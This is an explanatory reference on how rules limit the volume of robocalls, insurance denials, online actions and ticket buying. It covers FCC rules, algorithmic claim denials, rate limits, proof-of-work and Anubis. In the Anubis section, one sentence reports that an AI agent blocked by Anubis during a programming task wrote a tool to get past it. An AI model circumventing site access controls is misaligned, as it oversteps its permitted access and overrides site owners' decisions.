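The voice rule has survived a change in technology, but a regulator can still make exceptions to it. On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices, including AI ones, in calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. According to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), the group argues that the change would reach voters in more languages, make polls more accurate and remove a restraint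 on free speech. Its president told Reuters, in *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026), that political speech should be treated like calls about deliveries, bank accounts and doctors' appointments. The comparison is weak, because a delivery notice goes to someone expecting a parcel, while a campaign can call everyone.

Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Some laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a waiver could weaken a major deterrent. Comments closed on 19 October. EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the FCC had no plans to move towards an order. Louisiana, Tennessee and Vermont passed laws in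 2026 that require disclosure in certain AI-generated campaign messages, which may stop people from being fooled but doesn't reduce the number of calls.

### Judges after McLaughlin

In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that trial judges in private lawsuits do not have to follow the FCC's interpretations of the robocall law. The National Consumer Law Center's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* says the decision fundamentally changes how courts treat the agency's orders.

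The effects appeared within weeks, when two federal trial courts reached opposite conclusions on the same day about text messages, according to the law firm Troutman (2025). A company that texts customers nationwide may therefore face different rules in different courts until appeals judges settle the matter.

A judge could now also reject the ruling on AI voices, but that seems unlikely because a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The rule that telemarketers must get written consent is more vulnerable to challenge, because the Act requires only "prior express consent" and the FCC added the requirement that it be in writing.

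### What the counts can show

YouMail, which sells call protection, estimates how many robocalls Americans receive. Its totals were roughly 50 to 55 billion in each of the past five years, including 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports 48.7 billion for the twelve months to July 2026, although monthly volume had risen by more than 15 per cent since October. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49 per cent of July's calls. The rest included payment reminders and notifications, which people often want.

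The FTC's complaint figures changed much more. They run by fiscal year, which ends in September.

| Fiscal year | Complaints about robocalls | Complaints about live callers | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.43 million | 1.10 million | 5.01 million |
| 2022 | 1.84 million | 0.89 million | 3.05 million |
| 2023 | 1.16 million | 0.73 million | 2.12 million |
| 2024 | 1.10 million | 0.76 million | 2.09 million |
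| 2025 | 1.60 million | 0.80 million | 2.62 million |

Complaints about unwanted calls were about 48 per cent lower than in 2021, but when the FTC announced these figures it said that the calls themselves had fallen by that much. The agency warns in its data book that the complaints are unverified and do not come from a survey. Complaints may have fallen because phone companies blocked or labelled more of the worst calls, or because people stopped bothering to report them. In 2025 people made about one robocall complaint for every 33,000 robocalls that YouMail counted.

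Caller authentication is one possible reason for the fall. Since June 2021, large phone companies have had to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to each call, with a rating of how sure the company is that the caller may use the number shown. The recipient's phone company then checks the signature. This makes it harder to fake a number, but a scammer who has rented a real one can get a valid signature. The system also depends on companies that profit from carrying calls. Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls the highest rating although the number was false, and later paid $1 million to settle with the FCC.

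Complaints fell by 39 per cent in the fiscal year after authentication began, while YouMail's totals hardly moved. The timing alone is not enough to show that authentication caused the drop in complaints, because blocking and enforcement were also changing. The effect of *Duguid*, which was decided three months before authentication began, is just as hard to isolate. If the ruling had led to many more unwanted calls, complaints should have risen, but better blocking could have hidden the increase.

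These counts also cannot show how many calls Americans would receive without the 1991 Act. The Act may restrain American companies well and still leave the total high, because calling from abroad is cheap and foreign scammers rarely pay damages. According to *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026), scam robocalls and texts cost Americans $2 billion in 2025, or nearly 7 cents per message. At that return, scammers would lose money dialling by hand at 25 cents a call, but not clicking at 2 cents. But a worker abroad who earns $2 an hour could dial by hand for about 3 cents a call, so even a strict rule that a person must dial might not stop the scams.

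The penalty has a similar limit. If each call costs a cent, scammers would lose money once they had to pay $500 for about one call in 8,700. A company with an American office might well face that risk, but an anonymous caller overseas does not. Regulators have therefore targeted the networks that let such calls in. Phillips (2026) reported in *Fed up with robocalls?* that the FCC voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers.

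### The callers' objections

Businesses complain that the Act punishes them for calls that did little harm. A company that sends one unlawful text to 100,000 people could owe $50 million, or $150 million if it acted knowingly. It may have meant to text only customers who had agreed, but some of them had since given up their numbers. Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clarifies District Courts' Independence from FCC's TCPA Interpretations* calls the Act "one of the most dangerous class-action devices in history". Husch Blackwell is a law firm, and such firms defend the companies being sued, but the arithmetic partly supports its view. The damages have to be large enough to make one person sue, so they become enormous when lawyers combine the claims. Levenson (2021), in *Supreme Court Sides with Facebook and Limits Federal Robocall Ban*, expected *Duguid* to reduce these cases significantly.

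The other objection is that the rules block messages people want, such as a bank's warning about a suspicious payment. In 2024 the FCC adopted a rule that would have treated an opt-out from one kind of message as an opt-out from all of a company's robocalls and automated texts, but it never took effect. Under the replacement, in force since 25 November 2026, a company may apply an opt-out from an informational message only to that category of message (Gayed, 2026, *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*). A customer can therefore stop payment reminders and keep fraud alerts. But companies may also choose the only way people can opt out, and if that way is awkward, customers will have to do more work to stop a message than the company did to send it.

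## Doctors who must review insurance denials

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to refuse 50 claims. "We literally click and submit," the doctor said. Some robocallers hired people to do similar work, clicking a button so that the calling equipment would not count as an autodialler.

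Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, usually because the insurer considers the treatment unnecessary. Like the verification of benefit matches, this review must be done by a person, and for a long time it also limited how many claims an insurer could afford to refuse.

### Why insurers used to pay small claims

Traditionally, a nurse screened each claim and passed doubtful ones to a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Refusing a $100 blood test therefore cost more than paying for it, and insurers often paid for such tests without looking at the file. Insurers also paid small claims when no doctor had time to review them, which protected patients even though nobody had designed the process to do so.

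Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna hired in 2010 to find savings, led the team that removed this cost. He said that he had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. Cigna's version is called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", and former employees described three steps:

1. Cigna lists the diagnoses for which it accepts each test or treatment.
2. Software compares incoming claims with the list and approves those that match.
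3. The software sends the mismatches to a medical director, who signs the refusals in batches without opening a patient's file.

A 2014 company presentation shows why this was attractive. Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve test without review. Cigna officials estimated that adding the test to the list would let the company refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The saving of about $135 per refusal was less than the cost of refusing a claim by hand, so refusing these claims made financial sense only once software made it cheaper. Cigna added the test despite the presentation's warning of "a negative customer experience".

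### 1.2 seconds per claim

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PXDX in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims. In total, the doctors spent about 100 hours. At ten minutes per claim, the same work would have required about 150 doctors working full time for those two months.

That director's signature was on a letter to Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland who had bone pain. His own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, although he was unlikely to have one on record without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

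Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings. It added that the review happens after treatment, so patients lose payment but not care. Muney argued that the system blocks unneeded or harmful treatment, and that reviewing every refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and make medicine more expensive. He has a point about simple errors, since a doctor adds little when a claim has the wrong code. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, also reject wrongly coded claims automatically, but they do not use that system to refuse payment on medical grounds.

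Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) describes the main ruling so far. The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its directors did this by using the software. Judge Dale Drozd held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain wording. But he dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. The patients may therefore have had a right to a doctor's judgment but not to payment.

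That ruling decided only whether the allegations were strong enough for the case to proceed. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies that PXDX is an "algorithm". The company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In the same document, the parties proposed to finish arguing in March 2027 about whether the case can be a class action. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

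### The nH Predict lawsuit

PXDX is used on bills for treatment that patients have already had, while nH Predict, the software in the best-known case against UnitedHealth, is used on patients who are still in a nursing facility. Made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, it compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

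His estate and others filed the lawsuit in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. A spokesperson for Optum, another UnitedHealth company, replied that the tool is only a guide for families and care providers, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

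Whether a tool is only a guide depends partly on what happens to employees who ignore it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days the software projected. If the goal applied to each patient, staff could depart from a 20-day projection by only about five hours. They would have had more room if it applied only to the average, because they could have offset some much longer stays by sending other patients home early.

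In February 2025 a federal judge let two contract claims proceed but dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrode them. As in the Cigna case, the insurer's own documents mattered most, because in them UnitedHealth had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose records on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated the staff who recommended when care should end, but it can withhold the source code and data. The order cites a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is suggestive, but UnitedHealth adopted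 naviHealth's management and its software together, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, admits that Lokken had the fractures and that the company did not cover his care after the refusal, but denies nearly everything else. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for a class action and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. The court has since told the parties to propose new dates. Three years after the lawsuit began, no court has decided whether doctors or software ended Lokken's cover.

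### What the new laws require

California responded to such cases with the Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025. State law already required a licensed health professional to make medical refusals, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on that older rule. SB 1120 added that software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and it lists what the professional must consider. Despite its title, the Act also lets licensed professionals who are not physicians make these decisions, provided they are competent in the clinical issue.

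Other states passed similar laws in 2025, some of which took effect in 2026. Separate federal rules apply to Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for older and disabled people.

| Rule | Who must decide on a refusal | What the decision must rest on | Checks on the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, January 2025 | A physician or other licensed professional competent in the issue | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | Regulators can inspect the software; the notice to the provider names the person responsible |
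| Texas, September 2025 | Not an automated system, even "partly" | Not stated in the AI provision | The regulator can audit the use of the system at any time |
| Maryland, October 2025 | Not software | The patient's own history and circumstances, not group data alone | Insurers report every quarter whether software played a part in refusals |
| Nebraska, January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis | Not stated in the AI provision | Insurers must disclose that they use AI |
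| Arizona, July 2026 | The insurer's medical director, who must review each case individually | Independent medical judgment, not only someone else's recommendation | None specific to the review |
| Medicare Advantage, January 2024 | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise | The patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes | Patients can appeal to an independent reviewer |

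Nebraska's wording is the weakest, because an insurer can argue that a doctor's signature gives the decision a second basis. Arizona's is harder to satisfy with a signature, since a doctor who refuses 50 claims with one click has not reviewed them individually, though clicking 50 times might look like individual review. Texas has the broadest ban, but it is unclear whether it covers systems like PXDX. If software selects the claims and a doctor refuses nearly all of them, the software has arguably made part of each decision, although the insurer would say that it only sorted them.

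The Medicare agency has addressed predictions like nH Predict's more directly. In 2024 it told insurers that an algorithm may assist a decision, but that a predicted length of stay alone cannot justify ending a patient's care.

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of reviews per doctor. There are reasons not to set such limits, since some claims do take only seconds and a doctor could meet a minimum time by leaving a file open on the screen. The state laws also generally do not bind Medicare Advantage plans, or employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer like Cigna only to administer the plan.

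### How a signature can replace a judgment

Officials at the Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law. Even an honest doctor could fall into this habit. Suppose, for illustration, that 98 per cent of the software's proposed refusals are correct. A doctor who signs them all will be right 98 per cent of the time and will soon learn that checking rarely changes anything. Across 300,000 refused claims, 6,000 refusals would still be wrong.

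Employers can make the problem worse by pressing doctors to work faster. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. The mistake would almost certainly have led to a denial, but Day corrected it. She said her bosses told her to work faster and put her on a performance plan. When an insurer penalises doctors for taking the time to catch errors, human review no longer serves its purpose.

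Four design features could make a signature more meaningful:

- **Individual records.** The doctor would have to write down which facts about this patient justify the refusal. This rules out batch signing, but AI can now draft a plausible reason for every file.
- **Named responsibility.** Van Terheyden's letter already had a doctor's name on it, so a name is not enough. It has to expose the doctor to some consequence, such as a complaint to the medical board.
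- **Audits of time spent.** Cigna already tracks the minutes its doctors spend on reviews, so the data exist, although Day's account suggests that managers used them to demand more speed.
- **Automatic approval.** If nobody reviews a request in time, the insurer has to pay.

Regulators could audit these reviews by counting each doctor's refusals, without timing anyone. The doctor who refused van Terheyden's claim refused about 60,000 in one month. Even if she had done nothing else for 160 working hours, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Counting refusals would expose the worst cases with little effort, though a lower count would not prove that a doctor was careful.

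An audit also has to examine how an insurer applies its policies to patients. In *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in November that a review by UnitedHealth had found minor problems in how the company develops its medical policies. The review did not examine how the company applies them to patients, which is the issue in the nH Predict case.

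Automatic approval changes the insurer's incentives most, because an insurer that neglects a request must cover the treatment. Michigan treats a non-urgent request for approval as granted if the insurer doesn't respond within seven days. In Medicare Advantage, a late decision counts as a refusal, which the patient may appeal. Michigan's rule brings back something like the old situation, in which insurers paid small claims that nobody had time to examine. But software can meet any deadline by refusing a request within a second. To protect patients from that, the law would have to require approval unless a doctor has reviewed the case in time, and regulators would need records that show whether one did. This rule would also make insurers pay for some useless treatment, and their other customers would bear part of the cost through higher premiums.

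### Few patients appeal

Insurers say that patients can appeal, and the appeals that patients do make often succeed. Potter cites figures showing that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these refusals, and more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found an even lower appeal rate that year in the plans sold on HealthCare.gov. Patients there appealed fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims, and insurers upheld 56 per cent of the refusals they reconsidered.

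These success rates cannot be read as error rates, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and an appeal may succeed because the doctor has sent in something that was missing the first time. The "90 per cent error rate" that critics attribute to nH Predict is based on appeals too. According to Potter, it comes from the lawsuit's allegation that about 90 per cent of appeals succeeded, while only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If both numbers are right, about 0.18 per cent of all refusals were overturned, and the appeals do not establish how many of the 99.8 per cent that were not appealed were wrong.

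The low number of appeals is still a serious problem. If we assume that a quarter of the Medicare Advantage refusals that nobody appealed were wrong, insurers refused about 700,000 requests they should have approved. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PXDX refusal, so even if every appeal succeeded, 95 per cent of the refusals would stand. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that from a cost perspective it makes sense for an insurer to refuse everything and see which claims come back on appeal.

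The effort has therefore moved from the insurer to the patient. The insurer used to spend a few hundred dollars of staff time before it could refuse a $350 test. Now the patient, who is often ill, has to spend several hours, perhaps over months, to get the $350 back, and that effort is sludge when the claim is valid.

### When AI writes the appeal

AI can also make it easier for patients to appeal a denial. Fight Health Insurance, a free service that the software engineer Holden Karau launched in 2024, drafts an appeal from the denial letter and some details about the patient. Other services charge a fee.

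The nerve test shows how much this could matter. Suppose each appeal costs Cigna $200 to handle and half succeed (both invented figures).

| Share of patients who appeal | Appeals | Cost of handling them | Claims paid after all | Left of the $2.4 million saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 890 | $178,000 | $60,000 | $2.16 million |
| 50% | 8,900 | $1.78 million | $600,000 | $20,000 |

If half the patients appealed, the refusals would hardly be worth making. Easier appeals could restore some of the restraint insurers had when refusals took more work, without any new law.

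The insurer can respond by using AI to handle the appeals too. At $1 per appeal, it would keep nearly $1.8 million of the saving even if half the patients appealed. Patients would then gain mainly from the appeals they win, and an outside reviewer might be the first person to read the file carefully. AI-written letters can also cite studies that don't exist, which a sick patient may not notice, and they help only people who know they can appeal.

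### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The government-run Medicare programme used to require very few approvals in advance. Potter puts the number at under 400,000 in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 Medicare began a six-year pilot called WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and some knee operations. Providers who don't request approval in advance face a review before Medicare pays.

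There is a good case for some friction, because automatic payment had made waste and fraud easy, and a review can protect both taxpayers and patients. Medicare spent more than $10 billion on skin substitutes alone in 2024, and some of the selected operations carry risks for patients who don't need them.

Under the pilot, only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, and a provider can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary. But Medicare pays the reviewing companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. A company therefore earns more when its clinicians agree with software that recommends refusal. Like the state laws, the pilot sets no minimum time for clinicians to review a request.

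## Rate limits on AI agents

The new insurance laws do not cap how many claims a doctor may refuse in a day. Such caps are routine on computer networks. A rate limit is a cap on how many actions an account, person or system may take in a given time. It is an obvious way to restore a limit on volume when an AI agent takes over work that used to take up a person's time. But most rate limits apply to each account separately, and an agent's owner can often get more accounts.

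### How a token bucket works

Many systems enforce their limits with an algorithm called a token bucket. A token here is a permit for one action.

1. Each account has a bucket that holds up to a fixed number of tokens, say 10.
2. The system adds tokens at a steady rate, say 100 a day (one every 14.4 minutes), and stops when the bucket is full.
3. Each action uses up one token.
4. When the bucket is empty, the system refuses further actions or makes them wait.

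Over a period of length t, an account can take at most B + rt actions, where B is the bucket size and r is the refill rate. With these numbers, the limit is 110 actions in the first day. The bucket size limits bursts, and the refill rate limits the long-run total. A simpler counter that resets at midnight would let an account take 100 actions just before midnight and another 100 just after.

### Who can set a limit

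A model's provider can limit how much each customer uses it. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket for organisations that connect their own software to its Claude models. New customers may start below the standard limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse. Even the lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests and 400,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Haiku 5.5. Output tokens are the pieces of text that a model produces. If a scam message takes 200 of them, one customer could write 2,000 messages a minute, or 2.9 million a day. The tier's spending cap of $500 a month would probably stop the customer sooner, after 500,000 messages if each costs a tenth of a cent.

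A provider's rate limit also restricts computing use, which is a poor guide to harm. Two thousand scam messages and two thousand translated sentences use about the same amount of computing, and the provider may not know what the customer does with either.

The site where an agent acts can count the actions that matter, such as messages sent or tickets bought, but it may not know who is behind them. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced which programs collect web pages for AI chatbots. The program that supplied the Chinese chatbot ERNIE presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a site that counted visits by declared AI programs would have missed it.

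The law can set a cap itself or punish people who evade somebody else's. American law on concert tickets does the latter.

### The price a limit adds

A limit per account costs an abuser only as much as it costs to get more accounts. Identity cost is the price of one more account or credential that counts as a separate user. If an account costs I, allows m actions a day and lasts d days before the site closes it, the abuser gets m × d actions from it, so

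price per action = I / (m × d)

| Identity cost | Actions allowed per day | Days the account lasts | Actions per account | Added price per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | $0.0001 |
| $0.10 | 2 | 10 | 20 | $0.005 |
| $20 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | $0.02 |
| $20 | 100 | 1 | 100 | $0.20 |
| $20 | 2 | 10 | 20 | $1 |

A limit of 100 messages a day is almost free to evade when accounts cost ten cents each. Sending a million messages in a day takes 10,000 accounts, which cost $1,000 and last for another nine days. Over all ten days, each message costs a hundredth of a cent. Cutting the limit to two a day raises that only to half a cent. If each account requires a $20 identity, the same cut raises the cost per message from two cents to a dollar.

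A dollar would stop junk messages that earn the abuser a few cents each. But in the cost model at the beginning of this reference, most people would still be profitable to harm at that price.

The stricter cap also restricts honest users. Suppose a site has 1,000 of them, of whom 900 take one action a day, 90 take ten and 10 take eighty. A cap of 100 actions a day would affect none of them, while a cap of two would affect 100. Those 100 people account for most of the site's activity, so total honest activity would fall from 2,600 actions a day to 1,100. The heavy users probably include volunteers who answer other people's questions, small shops and people who organise football teams.

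Raising the identity cost alone does little to separate honest users from abusers. An honest user who pays $20 and acts once a day for five years pays about one cent per action. An abuser who uses the full cap of 100 actions a day for ten days pays two cents. The difference becomes large only if the site lowers the cap or finds abusers sooner. Closing a bad account after one day instead of ten multiplies the abuser's price per action by ten without raising the price for honest users, provided the site doesn't close their accounts by mistake. Detection therefore deserves more attention than the cap, which is what people usually argue about.

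The formula assumes that abusers buy their identities. If they steal accounts or hijack other people's computers, the value of I may be close to zero, and the owners bear the cost.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp ran the largest experiment with limits on ordinary users. Rumours about child kidnappers had spread through the messaging app in India and led to the killing of more than two dozen innocent people. WhatsApp could not remove the rumours because it cannot read its users' encrypted messages, so it tried to slow all forwarding. According to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding*, the company tested a limit of five chats at once in India and removed the quick-forward button beside photos and videos. It extended the limit to the rest of the world in 2019.

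Mozilla's *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions* reproduces WhatsApp's figures on its forwarding limits. The five-chat limit reduced forwarding by more than 25 per cent. In 2020 WhatsApp limited messages already forwarded at least five times to one chat at a time, and the number of such messages fell by more than 70 per cent. Since 2022, a message already forwarded at least once can go to only one group at a time.

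These are large effects for a few extra taps, but they are changes in forwarding, which is not a direct measure of harm. WhatsApp pointed out that people also forward helpful information and funny videos, and told Mozilla that the limits affect many harmless messages. Mozilla had asked WhatsApp to add another pause before forwarding during elections, but WhatsApp refused. Mozilla replied that nobody outside WhatsApp could judge whether the existing limits were enough without knowing how the company measured success.

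Modelling suggests that the limits do more to delay a rumour than to stop it. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, collected images from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and used the groups' overlapping membership to simulate how a message spreads. In the simulation, one user sends the message to a limited number of groups, everyone in those groups sees it, and some of them send it on. A limit of five groups slowed the spread by up to a hundred times compared with the original limit of 256, but a sufficiently viral message still reached the whole network quickly. When the simulation used the actual gaps between posts in India, 60 per cent of users saw the message within 200 minutes, even with the five-group limit.

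Delay can still help, because about 80 per cent of the images in the study circulated for two days or less. A rumour that spreads slowly enough may die out before it reaches most people, and one that arrives after an election cannot change the result. But the model covers only public political groups, where strangers pass things on more readily than families do.

A later study, *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024), examined about 10 million messages in 1,101 Brazilian political WhatsApp groups while the limits were in force, and found the restrictions easy to circumvent. WhatsApp labels content that people have forwarded many times, but 59 per cent of the duplicates of such content lacked the label. The one-chat limit depends on a message's forwarding history, so it doesn't apply to a fresh copy of a picture.

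Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, studied 5,953 groups in northern India and estimated that harmful messages reached about five times as many people as normal ones. That comparison overstates the difference, because the fact-checker labelled only messages that people had already forwarded many times. Compared with harmless messages that were just as popular, harmful ones reached nearly twice as many people. Harmful messages therefore still spread further with the forwarding limits in place, but the study doesn't show what effect the limits had, since it has no comparison without them.

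WhatsApp's results are probably weak evidence about AI agents. Its limit caps how many chats a person can forward a message to at once, but people can reach more by forwarding it again. Forwarding fell because most people don't bother, whereas the repetition wouldn't deter an agent. WhatsApp relies on closing accounts to combat automated senders, and it closes more than 8 million a month. If each account cost ten cents to replace (an invented price), senders would together lose about $800,000 a month, which is not much for a worldwide industry.

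### Paying with computation

One way around the problem of cheap accounts is to charge for each action, so that opening a new account saves nothing. The email puzzle mentioned at the beginning of this reference does this with computing time instead of money. In the original proposal, Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, called the puzzle a pricing function and gave it three properties:

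- It is moderately hard to compute. Their example takes ten seconds.
- It is easy to check, in a hundredth of a second in the same example.
- Computing it many times brings no discount, so a thousand solutions take about a thousand times as long as one.

In the simplest version of the scheme, the sender must find the square root of a number x modulo a large prime p, which is a number y whose square leaves the same remainder as x when divided by p. Finding y takes roughly a thousand multiplications for a 1,024-bit prime, but the recipient can check it with one. The sender's computer derives x from the message, the time and the recipient's address, so nobody can reuse an answer for another recipient.

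Dwork and Naor foresaw that their scheme would also penalise useful bulk mail, such as a call for papers. They let recipients exempt people they knew, and proposed an authority that would hold a secret shortcut and sell cheap solutions to approved bulk senders. Later versions, such as Adam Back's hashcash, dropped the authority, so they could not make exceptions this way.

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, revised in 2004, Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard a puzzle computers would have to solve before sending each email to deter spam. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want another $1 a day in profit. At the tenth of a cent per email that advertisers had once paid, the spammer would need to send 2,000 emails a day. To prevent this, each puzzle would have to take at least 43.2 seconds.

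Spammers also hijack other people's computers, so they don't pay for the computing. If they controlled a million machines, cutting spam to 1 per cent of legitimate mail would require limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, which would then take almost six hours of computing.

An average user could just about manage either puzzle, but many people send more email than average. In data from a large British internet provider, the two puzzles would have stopped between 0.62 and 1.56 per cent of senders from sending their usual daily mail. Counting by the hour raised the figure to between 5 and 13 per cent. The hourly count is more realistic because people switch on their computers and send several emails at once, while a spammer's machine can run all night. Laurie and Clayton concluded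 that requiring a puzzle for every email was unworkable. Such a scheme needs legitimate and abusive use to differ by several orders of magnitude, but here they differed only by a factor of four to eight.

Their figures are more than twenty years old, but the objection applies to any scheme that makes users spend computing time. Abusers can choose or steal fast machines, while honest users have to use the ones they own.

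### Anubis and the AI scrapers

Requiring computation in exchange for access has nevertheless come back. Anubis is a free program that website owners install to keep out scrapers, which copy pages in bulk, often to supply AI companies. Heavy scraping can overload a small site. Before showing a page, Anubis makes the visitor's browser guess numbers until one, combined with a given text, produces a scrambled result that begins with four zeros. This takes about 65,000 guesses on average. The visitor then gets a pass that normally lasts a week.

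In August 2025, Ormandy's *Anubis* estimated what this would cost a scraper. If 11,508 sites used Anubis (the number of people who had bookmarked it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code), a small computer that Google provides for free could earn a week's access to all of them in about six minutes, and the cost to a company with a data centre would be effectively zero.

The weekly pass is the main weakness, because it breaks the rule that solving many puzzles should take as much work per puzzle as solving one. A scraper can solve one puzzle and then copy as many pages as the site allows. In the price formula, the pass is an account that lasts seven days and takes a fraction of a second of computing to get. Unless the site also limits how many pages each pass can fetch, the computing needed per page falls towards zero.

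The Anubis puzzle slows honest visitors the most. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, estimated that it takes about a hundred times longer to solve in a browser than in a program written for the purpose, and that a person waits one to five seconds in all. At an assumed 10 million challenges a day and two seconds each, people would spend about 230 years waiting every year. The wait, which Zakaria calls a regressive tax, is longest on old phones, and text-only browsers may not get in at all.

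Site owners can reasonably reply that Anubis has worked. In March 2025 a system administrator at GNOME, an open-source software project, reported that only about 3 per cent of 81,000 requests received over two and a half hours had passed the puzzle. Some of the other 97 per cent may have come from people who gave up, but most probably came from scrapers that never attempted it. If so, Anubis kept the scrapers out because their operators had not written code to solve the puzzle, and the cost of the computing hardly mattered. That protection depends on the effort of writing such code, which AI also reduces. When Anubis blocked an AI agent that was helping Zakaria with a programming task, the agent wrote a tool to get past it.

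### Ticket limits and the BOTS Act

Where technical limits are easy to evade, a law can punish the evasion. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, leaves ticket sellers to decide how many concert tickets a person may buy, but makes it illegal to get around the technical controls they use to enforce that limit. It also makes it illegal to resell tickets that the reseller knows, or should know, someone obtained that way.

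The FTC first used the Act in 2021, when it settled with three New York ticket brokers. The judgments totaled $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford more. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to enforce the Act rigorously. That August it sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that the company had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets in about fourteen months.

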